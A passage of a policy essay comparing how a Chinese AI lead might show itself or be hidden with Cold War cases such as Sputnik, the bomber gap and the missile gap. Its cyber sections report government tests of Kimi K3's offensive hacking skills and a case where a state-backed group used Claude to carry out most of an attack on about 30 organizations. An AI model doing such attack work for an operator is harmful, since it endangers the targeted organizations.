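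Even the basic facts stayed unclear. In November the *Financial Times* reported that the glider had fired a projectile over the South China Sea. Some experts thought it was an air-to-air missile and others a countermeasure against missile defenses, according to The Standard's *China fires hypersonic missile only country to possess such technology*. In April The Washington Times (2022) described an American report that the vehicle had flown about 24,800 miles in more than 100 minutes and struck a target on the ground. A miss of two dozen miles is only 0.1% of that distance, so one official might call the flight a success, while another might call it a miss because a missile that lands that far away is of little use against a military base. Nobody outside the governments involved could tell which description was fairer.

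### What the United States did about it

The Pentagon's first budget request after the test asked for $4.7 billion for hypersonic research, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. Sayler (2024), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, attributes the growing interest partly to progress in both Russia and China. But in early 2024 the Pentagon had still not set up a formal program to buy such weapons. Its request reached $6.9 billion for fiscal year 2025 and fell to $3.9 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These totals may not cover the same programs, but they don't suggest a lasting emergency. Some of the work has produced results, including the hypersonic launch tubes that the Navy finished installing on a destroyer, the USS Zumwalt, in January 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency*.

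Defenses against hypersonic weapons developed slowly. The Missile Defense Agency's funding request for them fell from $225.5 million for 2023 to $182 million for 2025, although the Pentagon was spending far more on satellites to track missiles. Congress ordered an interceptor to begin operating by the end of 2029, but the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) mentions reports that it might not arrive until 2035.

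The closest thing to a Sputnik-style reorganization was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its manager, General Guetlein, has what a senator at an April 2026 hearing called "extraordinary authorities" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). But Trump gave the order three and a half years after the Chinese test, and the shield is meant to stop ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles from several countries, so the test was probably one of many reasons for it.

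Some analysts never accepted that the threat was new, because China could already hit the United States with ordinary nuclear missiles, which American defenses were not designed to stop. Sputnik's rocket, by contrast, suggested that the American mainland would soon no longer be safe from attack.

### The anti-satellite test of 2007

Foreign observers could check an earlier Chinese test with their own instruments. On January 11, 2007, a Chinese missile destroyed Fengyun-1C, an old Chinese weather satellite, about 850 kilometers above the Earth. The collision left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Any country with suitable radar could detect the debris and work out from its orbits when and where the satellite had broken up. The Chinese government confirmed the test 12 days later.

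The evidence was about as good as it had been for Sputnik, but it did not show that China had passed the United States. An American fighter jet had shot down a satellite with a missile in 1985, and the US Navy destroyed another in February 2008.

### Why AI is hard to see in a weapon

Autonomy is harder to prove than a missile strike on a satellite, which debris can confirm. When a drone hits a tank, software may have chosen the target, but a person may also have steered the drone by radio, or engineers may have programmed its route the day before. Drone light shows already fly thousands of aircraft in perfect formation along paths planned in advance. To an audience, such a show can look more intelligent than a real combat swarm, which would probably be untidy.

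China's main showcase for new weapons is the Zhuhai Airshow, which was due to open on December 7, 2026. *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026) describes it as the only regular event where the public can see Chinese military hardware up close, and lists full-scale versions of two large combat drones, the CH-7 and CH-9, among the exhibits. Visitors can guess from a drone's shape how well it hides from radar, but they can't tell what it does when it loses contact with its operator.

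The organizers also planned mock helicopter assaults and counter-drone attacks. Collin Koh, a security scholar in Singapore, told Reuters that the show carries heavy "strategic signalling" and that China was presenting its new systems as able to work together. "Integration is the unknown," he added, because the Chinese military has no experience of modern battle (AsiaOne, *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show*, 2026). A few days before the opening, the state-backed arms maker Norinco unveiled a humanoid robot soldier. It will attract attention, but walking around an exhibition hall does not show that it can fight.

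One planned display combines remote command with autonomy, and spectators will find it hard to tell which is which. Hongshan is a system that coordinates drones, ground vehicles and boats. Its maker intends to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometers away, according to *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*. A Chinese military expert told the newspaper that the drones need to make some decisions themselves to compensate for satellite delays.

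The size of the delay shows how much a person could still do. If the signal goes through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometers up, it takes at least

2 × 35,786 km / 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.24 seconds

to reach the drones, and their video needs as long to come back. A delay of about half a second would make it hard for a person to dodge an interceptor. It would hardly matter to someone who was choosing targets or telling a group of drones to turn. A smooth performance in Inner Mongolia would therefore be consistent with clever software, with skilled operators in Zhuhai, or with both.

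### What is known about Chinese military AI

The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* describes the central war-fighting concept of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA wants to connect its sensors and weapons in one network and use AI to find weak points in American forces quickly. The Pentagon judges that China is still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need to fight this way, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

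The Pentagon also wrote that Chinese language models had come closer to American ones during 2024 and could help the PLA with cyber operations, military decisions and propaganda (quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*, 2025). None of these uses would be visible from outside. The same article reports that China used official accounts and fake Taiwanese ones to exaggerate the PLA's abilities during military exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024, which is a good reason to be careful with Chinese displays.

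Purchasing documents are harder to dismiss as propaganda because the PLA writes them for suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA was looking for AI in every domain, including tools to combine sensor data and advise commanders. These requests show what the PLA wanted to buy and may also show what it lacked.

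In September 2026, the research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state company that works on drone swarms, warned that hundreds of drones flying together easily impress people but are not necessarily effective in combat. It proposed judging a swarm on its ability to survive losses and interference, understand its surroundings, plan, carry out missions, and learn. In the institute's assessment, China has mastered large swarms of identical drones, but mixed swarms still have trouble when an enemy disrupts their communications, and tactics against an opponent who fights back are "still being explored" (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

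CETC sells drone technology and has an interest in more funding, so both its praise and its list of unsolved problems deserve some skepticism. Still, a Chinese defense company had little to gain by inventing weaknesses in Chinese swarms. Its assessment also makes the year's best-known display, state television's March 2026 broadcast of the Atlas system, look less conclusive. In Atlas, a command vehicle directs drones launched from the back of another vehicle. The broadcast was a signal in Jervis's sense, since its makers chose the conditions and edited the footage.

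In March 2026, American intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI. But the security specialist Carlos Perez told The Cipher Brief (2026) that outsiders have limited knowledge of the models China does not release, so the real gap might be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. The article also argues that a few months' lead in models means little on the battlefield, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. If that is right, China could field better military AI than the United States even if its best models were still behind.

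### A swarm, a pilot and a faster war

A large drone swarm that kept working under jamming would be an impressive demonstration, provided that outsiders could rule out scripts and remote control. Chance is a good defense against scripts. Suppose an independent umpire waits until the swarm is airborne and then places a target at random in one of ten locations. A swarm flying to a location fixed in advance would be right once in ten flights, and five times in a row with a probability of only

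(1/10)⁵ = 1 in 100,000

Random placement would not rule out a human operator, so the umpire would also need to block radio and satellite links and measure the interference independently. Jamming would not stop a person from steering a drone through a trailing fiber-optic cable, as both sides have done in the war in Ukraine, but hundreds of drones with cables would be easy to spot. The umpire could also disable some of the drones in midair and see whether the others took over their tasks. No country, including China, has published anything like this.

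An AI pilot that beat human pilots would be easier for the public to understand, but it would not be new. In August 2020, an American program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organized by DARPA. The program received exact information about its opponent's position, which a real fighter must gather with its own sensors. In 2023, AI flew a modified F-16 in practice fights against an F-16 flown by a human, but the Air Force did not publish who won.

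A Chinese win in a simulator would raise the same question about what information the program had received. In real aircraft, very sharp turns could show that nobody was on board, but someone on the ground might still be flying the plane. A satellite link would make this difficult, because a jet moving at 300 meters per second covers 150 meters during a half-second delay. A short-range radio link adds almost no delay, so observers would again have to block the radio or search the aircraft for a receiver. The most convincing demonstration would be a match against American pilots, similar to AlphaGo's games against Ke Jie, with flight data from both planes. Neither air force is likely to agree, because the match would show the other side how its pilots fight.

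In a real war, AI might shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. The forces under attack would know how soon they came under fire after moving a vehicle or switching on a radar, and hundreds of such cases would be hard to stage. But an army can also become faster by buying more drones or letting junior officers shoot without asking. This matters for China in particular because writers in the PLA's newspaper have complained that drone warfare is too fast for the Chinese chain of command and have pointed to Delta, Ukraine's digital battlefield system, as a model. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let its officers decide to fire on their own, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026).

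Captured equipment could help distinguish between these explanations. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that it had taken apart a Russian attack drone and found an onboard Nvidia computing module that could recognize targets. If investigators recovered a drone with its software intact, they could run the program on new images and measure how well it worked. They have had little opportunity to do this with Chinese weapons, since China has not fought a major war since 1979.

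### Kimi K3 in British and American cyber tests

Outsiders can test Chinese AI's cyber capabilities directly. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's release, and was updated in August. In its simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 tasks based on known flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the tasks on average.

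| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Overall score on the 41 tasks | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with full control, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The sample of network attacks is small but informative. If K3, with one success, and the American model with seven were equally able, a gap at least this large in the American model's favor would occur only about 1% of the time. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June. The testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

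The assessment has several limits. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a way through. A model that completes the attack can therefore break into small, poorly defended networks once someone gives it initial access, but it might fail against a well-defended network such as a bank's. UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they based K3's overall cyber rating on the 41 tasks alone, which gave it a wide margin of error. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

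K3 was much further behind on cyber tests than on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might be the reason. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a developer that trained its model on Claude's answers would have collected few useful examples. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot spent less effort on cyber skills than on coding and office work. Moonshot has since reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a low score doesn't always show the most a developer could achieve.

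If The Decoder is right, a Chinese model that beat American ones at cyber tasks would be hard to explain as a copy, because American companies withhold the answers it would have needed to copy.

### Why a real cyberattack is ambiguous

A successful attack on American networks would frighten people more than a test score, but it would be weaker evidence about Chinese AI. Attackers hide who they are, and governments usually deny responsibility. The victim's government may name a culprit on the basis of secret evidence, which the public can't check, as with the hypersonic story of 2021. Few traces show whether a person or a program carried out the attack. Speed is one clue, since software can send requests faster than anyone could type, but ordinary automated tools do that too.

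A cyberattack may also succeed because defenses are weak. In 2024, American officials accused the Chinese group Salt Typhoon of breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies. A White House official said that in one case, a single administrator's account had access to more than 100,000 routers. An attacker who obtained that account would not have needed advanced AI. The public hears mostly about successful attacks. An attacker who gets into 1% of 1,000 targeted organizations will have ten victims, and few people will learn about the 990 failed attempts.

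Even a proven Chinese cyberattack using AI might rely on another country's model and so reveal little about Chinese AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese government sponsored had used Claude, an American model, to attack about 30 organizations, and that Claude had done most of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded.

A Chinese developer could offer much clearer evidence without attacking anyone. It could privately report a large number of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used American software to the companies responsible, whose engineers would confirm each one. Chinese law has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government since 2021, so a skeptic could reasonably object that officials might have given the developer a stockpile of human discoveries and credited its AI. The developer could answer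 this by finding flaws in software released only days before.

### A swarm against American jammers

A drone swarm that kept working while American forces jammed it would come closest to the conditions of the Sputnik shock in 1957. This might happen near US Navy ships in the western Pacific without either side firing a shot. The Americans would know what interference they had transmitted and when, so China could not have arranged the test in its favor.

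| Condition | Swarm against American jamming | AI pilot in a match | Faster targeting in a war | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptible to laypeople | Yes, on video | Yes | Yes, in its results | Only if services fail |
| Checkable by the target with its own means | Yes | Only if Americans take part | Partly | Partly |
| Hard to fake | Mostly | Only in real aircraft | Yes for the speed, no for the role of AI | No for the role of AI |
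| Plainly the rival's own work | Probably | Less so, after the American trials | Probably | No |
| Contrary to expectation | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | No, since attacks are common |
| Tied to military power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Faster targeting would matter more than the other demonstrations, but only a war would reveal it, and by then the American and Chinese governments would have more urgent concerns than who led in AI. The drone swarm would be harder to attribute to American chips than Kimi K3 was, because a drone's onboard computer needs only a small fraction of the computing power used for a frontier model.

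The Navy might want to keep the encounter secret to avoid revealing which jamming had failed. China could then publish its own video, which Americans would have reason to doubt until their government confirmed it. If both governments gave the same account, what happened would be hard to deny.

Small, purpose-built programs control drones, and even good programs reveal little about a country's frontier models. Specialists would be right to raise this objection, much as Adenauer had a point about the Soviet missile in 1957. But many people who watched hundreds of Chinese drones fly through American jamming would probably still conclude that China was ahead in AI.

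## Why a leading state might hide its lead or fake one

The Soviet government kept its first atomic bomb test secret in 1949 and publicized its first satellite in 1957. It also boasted of missiles it did not have. If Chinese developers took the lead in AI, their government could likewise hide it or show it off, and a government that was behind could pretend to be ahead. Americans may therefore misjudge who leads if they rely on what they can see.

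### What a government gains by showing or hiding a weapon

*Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long (2017), begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks. The Soviets haven't yet told anyone about the machine, so it deters nobody. Real governments have a harder problem, because some of their capabilities work only while they stay secret. A new tank can still fight after the enemy learns about it, but a plan to disable enemy missiles through a software flaw fails if the enemy finds out and fixes the flaw.

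A government can't deter anyone with a capability it keeps secret. If it describes the capability without proof, a rival may not believe it, and if it demonstrates the capability, the rival can start work on a countermeasure. Green and Long (2020) conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that governments are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it with something similar and when the rival may struggle to counter it.

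A simplified version of this rule is to reveal the capability if

B > p × u × V

B is the political gain from revealing a capability, and V is its military value while secret. p is the probability that the rival would counter it, and u is the share of its value that the owner could not get another way.

Two Cold War cases illustrate the rule, using invented numbers. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed CANOPY WING, a program to disrupt Soviet military command systems. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. If V is 100 and both p and u are 0.9, the loss from revealing the program is 81, far more than a political gain of 10. In 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and the United States released intercepted radio conversations to show that the Soviet government was lying about it. The Americans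 had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications. If V is again 100, p is 0.2 and u is 0.3, the loss from revealing the intercepts is 6, less than the same gain of 10.

Thomas Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, focuses more on the rival's reaction. Hiding a capability delays that reaction, while revealing it can provoke one, which a government sometimes wants because the rival will waste money. Mahnken suggests that the United States could show off abandoned projects or hint at weapons that may not exist. He also recommends that governments consider how quickly they can take the next step. This matters a lot in AI because a developer with a better model almost ready loses little by releasing the current one.

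Secrecy also has drawbacks. Mahnken points out that a rival who doesn't know about a capability may become overconfident and risk a war. Soldiers also get less practice with secret weapons. The French army developed an early machine gun so secretly in the 1860s that it never worked out how best to use the gun, which had little effect in the war of 1870.

A government can also reveal part of a secret. James Holmes, reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145* (2020), suggests showing what a missile can do while hiding the technical details. The United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The Soviet Union learned that the aircraft were real, but American counterintelligence apparently fed it misleading information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

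### A chatbot, a codebreaking method and an automated researcher

A company that builds a better chatbot has to release it to make money from it. Rivals can then test it and perhaps distill it, but they can't make it stop working, and its developer will probably replace it within months anyway. The developer can also keep the model closed, as most leading American companies do, which is the kind of partial disclosure that Holmes recommends.

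A codebreaking method is a much better candidate for secrecy. It works only while the rival keeps using the weak encryption, and a rival that learns of the method can switch. Britain read many German messages during the Second World War and did not officially admit it until the 1970s. Before attacking some supply convoys in the Mediterranean, the British sent out a reconnaissance plane so that the Germans would think it had found the ships. An AI company may instead want to disclose what it finds. The December 2026 announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, gave people a reason to change their encryption, which an intelligence agency that wanted to read foreign messages would have avoided doing.

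An AI system that speeds up AI research is harder to place. A rival could not disable it by fixing a flaw, but could copy it, steal it, cut off its supply of chips or start a crash program. Secrecy would be valuable because the advantage grows with time. Suppose the system lets its developer progress s times as fast as a rival that starts level. If the developer hides it for h months and the rival then needs c months to copy it, the lead at the end, measured in months of the rival's earlier progress, is

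lead = (s − 1) × (h + c)

If the system doubles the developer's rate of progress and rivals need six months to copy it once it is revealed, hiding it for three months gives the developer a nine-month lead, and hiding it for a year gives an 18-month lead. The real figures are unknown, and research may not speed up so smoothly, but each month of secrecy adds to the lead as long as the system keeps working.

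The developer could still sell weaker models to pay for the work. Outsiders might notice that its products were improving unusually fast, but they would have to guess whether the cause was an automated researcher, more chips or better staff. A hidden lead looks most plausible in this case, and it would also matter most, since the rival might learn of it too late to catch up.

### China's reasons to show its progress

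Chinese AI companies need customers and investors. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) cites reports that Moonshot had raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and planned to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Hiding its best product would be very costly for such a company. Ian Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that publicity for Kimi K3 brought in so many users that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days to preserve computing power for existing ones.

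Open-weight models also give China influence abroad, because foreign companies build products on them, which they couldn't do if the developers kept the models secret. Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. The share of requests going to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to 30% in a year. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch to a cheaper model, so these figures exaggerate the change in the wider market.

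Prestige and recruitment are also reasons to reveal a lead. Researchers build their reputations on work that others can see, and some would avoid a laboratory that made them work under false names, as the Shenzhen chip project did. The government benefits when a Chinese model impresses foreigners, and it has also become less secretive about its weapons. Mahnken says the People's Liberation Army long concealed new capabilities under a policy of "hide and bide", partly to avoid a concerted foreign response. But in 2015 it paraded two new missiles, one known as the "Guam killer", and in 2019 it showed a missile with a hypersonic glider.

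### China's reasons to hide it

The American reaction to Kimi K3 shows the harm publicity can do. Within a week of the announcement, the White House had accused Moonshot of theft, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the government was taking a very close look at how China develops AI, as Duncan reports. The November rule on renting chips abroad followed. A model that was clearly ahead would attract even more attention than Kimi K3, which was behind.

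The greatest risk for China in revealing a lead would be an American crash program. The United States has more chips and more money, and it has not fully committed either to one national project. If the Chinese government expected its lead to be small or brief, it might prefer to hide it and leave Americans complacent. China would have less reason to hide a lead if American export controls were already about as tight as they can get, because it would then have less to lose. Global Times argues that the controls have failed and may have sped up Chinese progress, but Chinese developers who complain about the shortage of chips would probably disagree.

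Chinese state media have tried to claim credit for the country's technological achievements while discouraging alarm about them. On July 13, 2026, three days before Moonshot announced K3, People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) criticized Western analysts for describing Chinese breakthroughs as a new Sputnik moment. The Communist Party's newspaper wrote that the phrase carries Cold War connotations and "justifies zero-sum bloc confrontation". It presented Chinese AI as a public good for all humanity, rooted in an ancient tradition of harmony. But its opening sentence included hypersonic systems among China's "landmark technological breakthroughs", and these are hard to present as a public good.

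Two weeks earlier, Global Times had explained the "DeepSeek moment" by analogy with Sputnik, predicted more such moments and written that nothing could stop them. The two articles differ on the label, but both oppose American chip restrictions. They are poor evidence of a plan to hide a lead, because a government with such a plan would probably not want its newspapers to predict more surprises.

Companies and the government may also disagree about whether to reveal a lead. Moonshot gains customers from a famous model, while every Chinese developer suffers if the United States tightens its controls in response. A hidden Chinese lead would more likely be in a government laboratory or a project the government had taken over than in a company about to sell shares.

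### Why the visible gap can differ from the true one

Public comparisons use release dates, but developers have working models before they release them. If the true gap is the time between the dates on which two developers first reached the same ability in private, then

visible gap = true gap + follower's delay − leader's delay

where each delay is the time from having a model to releasing it. Suppose a Chinese developer is really six months behind and releases its model after one month, while the American company waits three months. The Chinese developer will appear to be only four months behind. Now suppose the Chinese developer is two months ahead, a true gap of −2, but waits six months while the American company waits one. It will appear to be three months behind. These figures are invented, but they show that a hidden lead can look exactly like a modest lag.

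American companies hold stronger models than the ones they sell. In 2026 these included Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the models behind the December encryption findings. Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate what such models can do, but British officials confirmed the encryption findings.

The US government made the visible gap smaller in 2026. Duncan reports that officials delayed the public release of the newest American models by several weeks because they worried that hackers would misuse them. David Zimmermann (2026) notes in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that the government lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards. Kimi K3 arrived soon afterwards. A three-week delay to an American model's release shrinks the visible gap by three weeks, even though neither country's developers have learned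 anything new.

Officials had a good reason for the delay, because a lead in cyber skills gives companies and governments time to fix their software before those skills spread. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Duncan in July that a Chinese open-weight model would match Mythos by the end of the year. But holding models back for safety also makes a rival look closer than it is, and K3 alarmed Washington just after officials had done so.

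Moonshot has also withheld some of its model's ability. According to China Daily, the company says it removed security-related data from two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the effect. It gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint. To succeed, the model had to run code of its own choosing on the target within three attempts. A version trained with the security-related data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%.

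The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but Maier is right to call the reduction modest. The released model is still much better at these tasks than Kimi K3 was. Outsiders can examine the released weights, but Moonshot's test is private, so they can't confirm how good the other version was. A skeptic could also read the announcement as advertising, since saying that a model had to be restrained implies that it is powerful. If the figures are accurate, anyone who tests K3.1 Pro's hacking skills will slightly underestimate what Moonshot can build.

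### How ten bombers became hundreds

In the 1950s the United States saw a Soviet lead in bombers that did not exist. At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten M-4s, a four-engine jet bomber then in production that NATO called the Bison, past the reviewing stand several times in different formations. These were probably all the Bisons in existence, but observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some aircraft are always under repair, analysts inferred that the Soviet Union might have 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Other accounts say observers thought they saw about 30 at the display.

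The trick mattered more because analysts extrapolated from it. They took the display as a sign of mass production and assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a large bomber force, as American leaders did. Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that between 1955 and 1957 American intelligence projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. Its leaders were not satisfied with the Bison and by the late 1950s had decided to concentrate on missiles.

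Analysts of Chinese AI could make a similar mistake by assuming that China's leaders want what American AI companies want. They could also count one achievement several times. Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so ten companies could build products on the same open model, and analysts could mistake the products for ten independent achievements.

American U-2 flights showed that the estimates of Soviet bombers were too high. In the summer of 1956 the planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. The photographs could not rule out Bisons elsewhere. In 1957 the official forecast was that the Soviet Union would have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959. A year later analysts cut it to between 100 and 150,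 according to a *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

The U-2 flights were secret, so the government couldn't explain why its numbers had changed. Members of Congress who didn't know about the planes saw only that officials were suddenly less worried, so the secrecy that protected the U-2 also prolonged the scare. In 1956 Congress had given the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower requested, much of it for B-52 bombers.

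### The missile gap

From 1954 to early 1957, American analysts expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was a good forecast. After Sputnik, they wrongly moved the date up to 1958 or 1959, a reaction Garthoff calls "somewhat panicked". Sputnik was a genuine achievement, but it made American estimates of the number of Soviet missiles worse.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized the mass production of intercontinental missiles. In a paper that June, the CIA accepted that production had begun, according to a study reprinted by Joan and John Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had stopped testing its missile for a long period. The U.S. Air Force thought the missile worked and was going into service, while CIA, Army and Navy analysts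 correctly suspected technical trouble.

The table shows how estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles for mid-1961 changed. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Missiles ready to launch in mid-1961 |
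|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| 1960, Air Force | 200 |
| 1960, CIA | 150 |
| 1960, Army and Navy | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25, with the Air Force at about 50 |
| Actual number, according to Garthoff | 4 |

The Air Force gave the highest estimates and stood to gain the most money from a large Soviet threat. Its analysts may have been sincere, since they had very little evidence, but the Army and Navy had less to gain and came closer to the truth. Garthoff also blames a habit of preparing for the worst case, because analysts believed that an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would only mean buying more defense than the country needed.

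The main difficulty was proving that the Soviet Union had almost no missiles, which required photographs of every likely launch site, whereas a single photograph could prove that it had some. Eisenhower approved only 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union in four years, and the planes could not cover such a large country. In August 1960, the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs than all the U-2 flights combined. Even in September 1961, analysts thought they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas.

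In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. On September 6 the CIA still had to reconcile American estimates that ranged from "a few" missiles to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department. Later that month the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25. American analysts attributed the low number to a Soviet decision to wait for a better missile.

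Khrushchev had real missiles but exaggerated which countries they could reach. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them aimed at Europe. China might also exaggerate a real strength in AI, for example by presenting a lead in video generation or robots as a general lead.

### Responses to false leads and hidden ones

Khrushchev hoped that the false missile gap would make the Soviet Union look stronger than the United States, but it helped spur an American buildup. After the Soviet missile test and Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programs for strategic attack. Some of these would have gone forward without Khrushchev's exaggeration, because the Soviet tests were real. Joan and John Bird judge that the United States was ahead in missiles by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. In October 1961 the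 Kennedy administration publicly let Khrushchev know that it knew he had been bluffing.

Overestimating a rival can increase danger as well as waste money. Garthoff points out that American analysts rarely considered that the Soviet Union might build weapons in response to American ones. If the United States started a crash AI program because it wrongly believed China was ahead, China might well respond with its own, which would start a real race.

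In normal times, a Chinese government that was behind would have good reason not to bluff, because it would risk tighter chip controls and an American crash program for prestige it could get more safely from real models. A crisis over Taiwan could change this. Benjamin Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, gives three reasons governments might reveal secret capabilities during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A claim to have an AI weapon could serve the same purposes whether or not it was true, and Americans would have only days to check it. Mahnken thinks revelations work better in peacetime, because a new weapon is unlikely to override the political reasons for a conflict that has already begun.

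During the Cold War, American intelligence tested its own conclusions for signs of Soviet trickery. The main defense, according to CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception*, was the slow collection of information "from independent and widely varied sources". This approach suits AI well because test scores, chip purchases and reports from engineers are hard to fake in the same direction at the same time. It helps less if a rival is hiding something and no source has reported anything unusual.

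A hidden lead can go unanswered for a long time, as American submarine warfare shows. In the 1960s the US Navy became very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. According to Green and Long, a spy ring eventually told the Soviet government, the Soviet Union took the countermeasures American leaders had feared, and the United States needed years to recover part of its ability. Before the spies reported the American advantage, the Soviet government had no reason to respond to it.

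## How belief in a rival's lead has changed governments

The US government reorganized after Sputnik, largely using plans and organizations it already had, even though most Americans did not panic and President Eisenhower did not think the satellite threatened the country. In 1983 Congress agreed to fund a large AI program partly out of fear of Japan, although the officials who proposed it thought Japan was well behind. In both cases, people in Washington used a rival's apparent lead to get changes they already wanted.

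### Eisenhower's reassurances

The day after Sputnik's launch, Eisenhower's press secretary called the satellite a matter of scientific interest and would not say whether it had any importance for defense. At a news conference with 245 reporters on October 9, 1957, Eisenhower was first asked what he would do about the Soviet satellite and a claimed Soviet intercontinental missile, when the United States had neither. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1957), he began by saying that the satellite and the missile were related only indirectly. He also said that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air," according to NASA, and that the satellite did not worry him at all.

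Eisenhower weakened this message by admitting that the satellite's weight had astonished American scientists, that the Soviets had probably gained a psychological advantage, and that he wished the United States were further ahead in missiles. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a 2024 book on Eisenhower, suggests that he would have been more convincing if he had expressed only his lack of concern. He also withheld his best evidence. Photographs from the secret U-2 flights suggested that the Soviets were still testing their missile and had not prepared to deploy it. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, advised him to tell the public about the flights, but Eisenhower refused because he did not want to endanger them.

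Eisenhower was right about the missiles, but his critics had a stronger case on the satellite. His deputy defense secretary told him on October 8 that an Army rocket could have put one into orbit at least a year earlier. In September 1956 the Army had flown a rocket 682 miles high, after warning its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put a satellite in the nose. The administration had kept the satellite program separate from military missiles so that it could share the scientific results and avoid delaying the weapons. These reasons were sensible, but critics could still blame a decision made by Eisenhower's own government.

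### The Gaither report and Johnson's hearings

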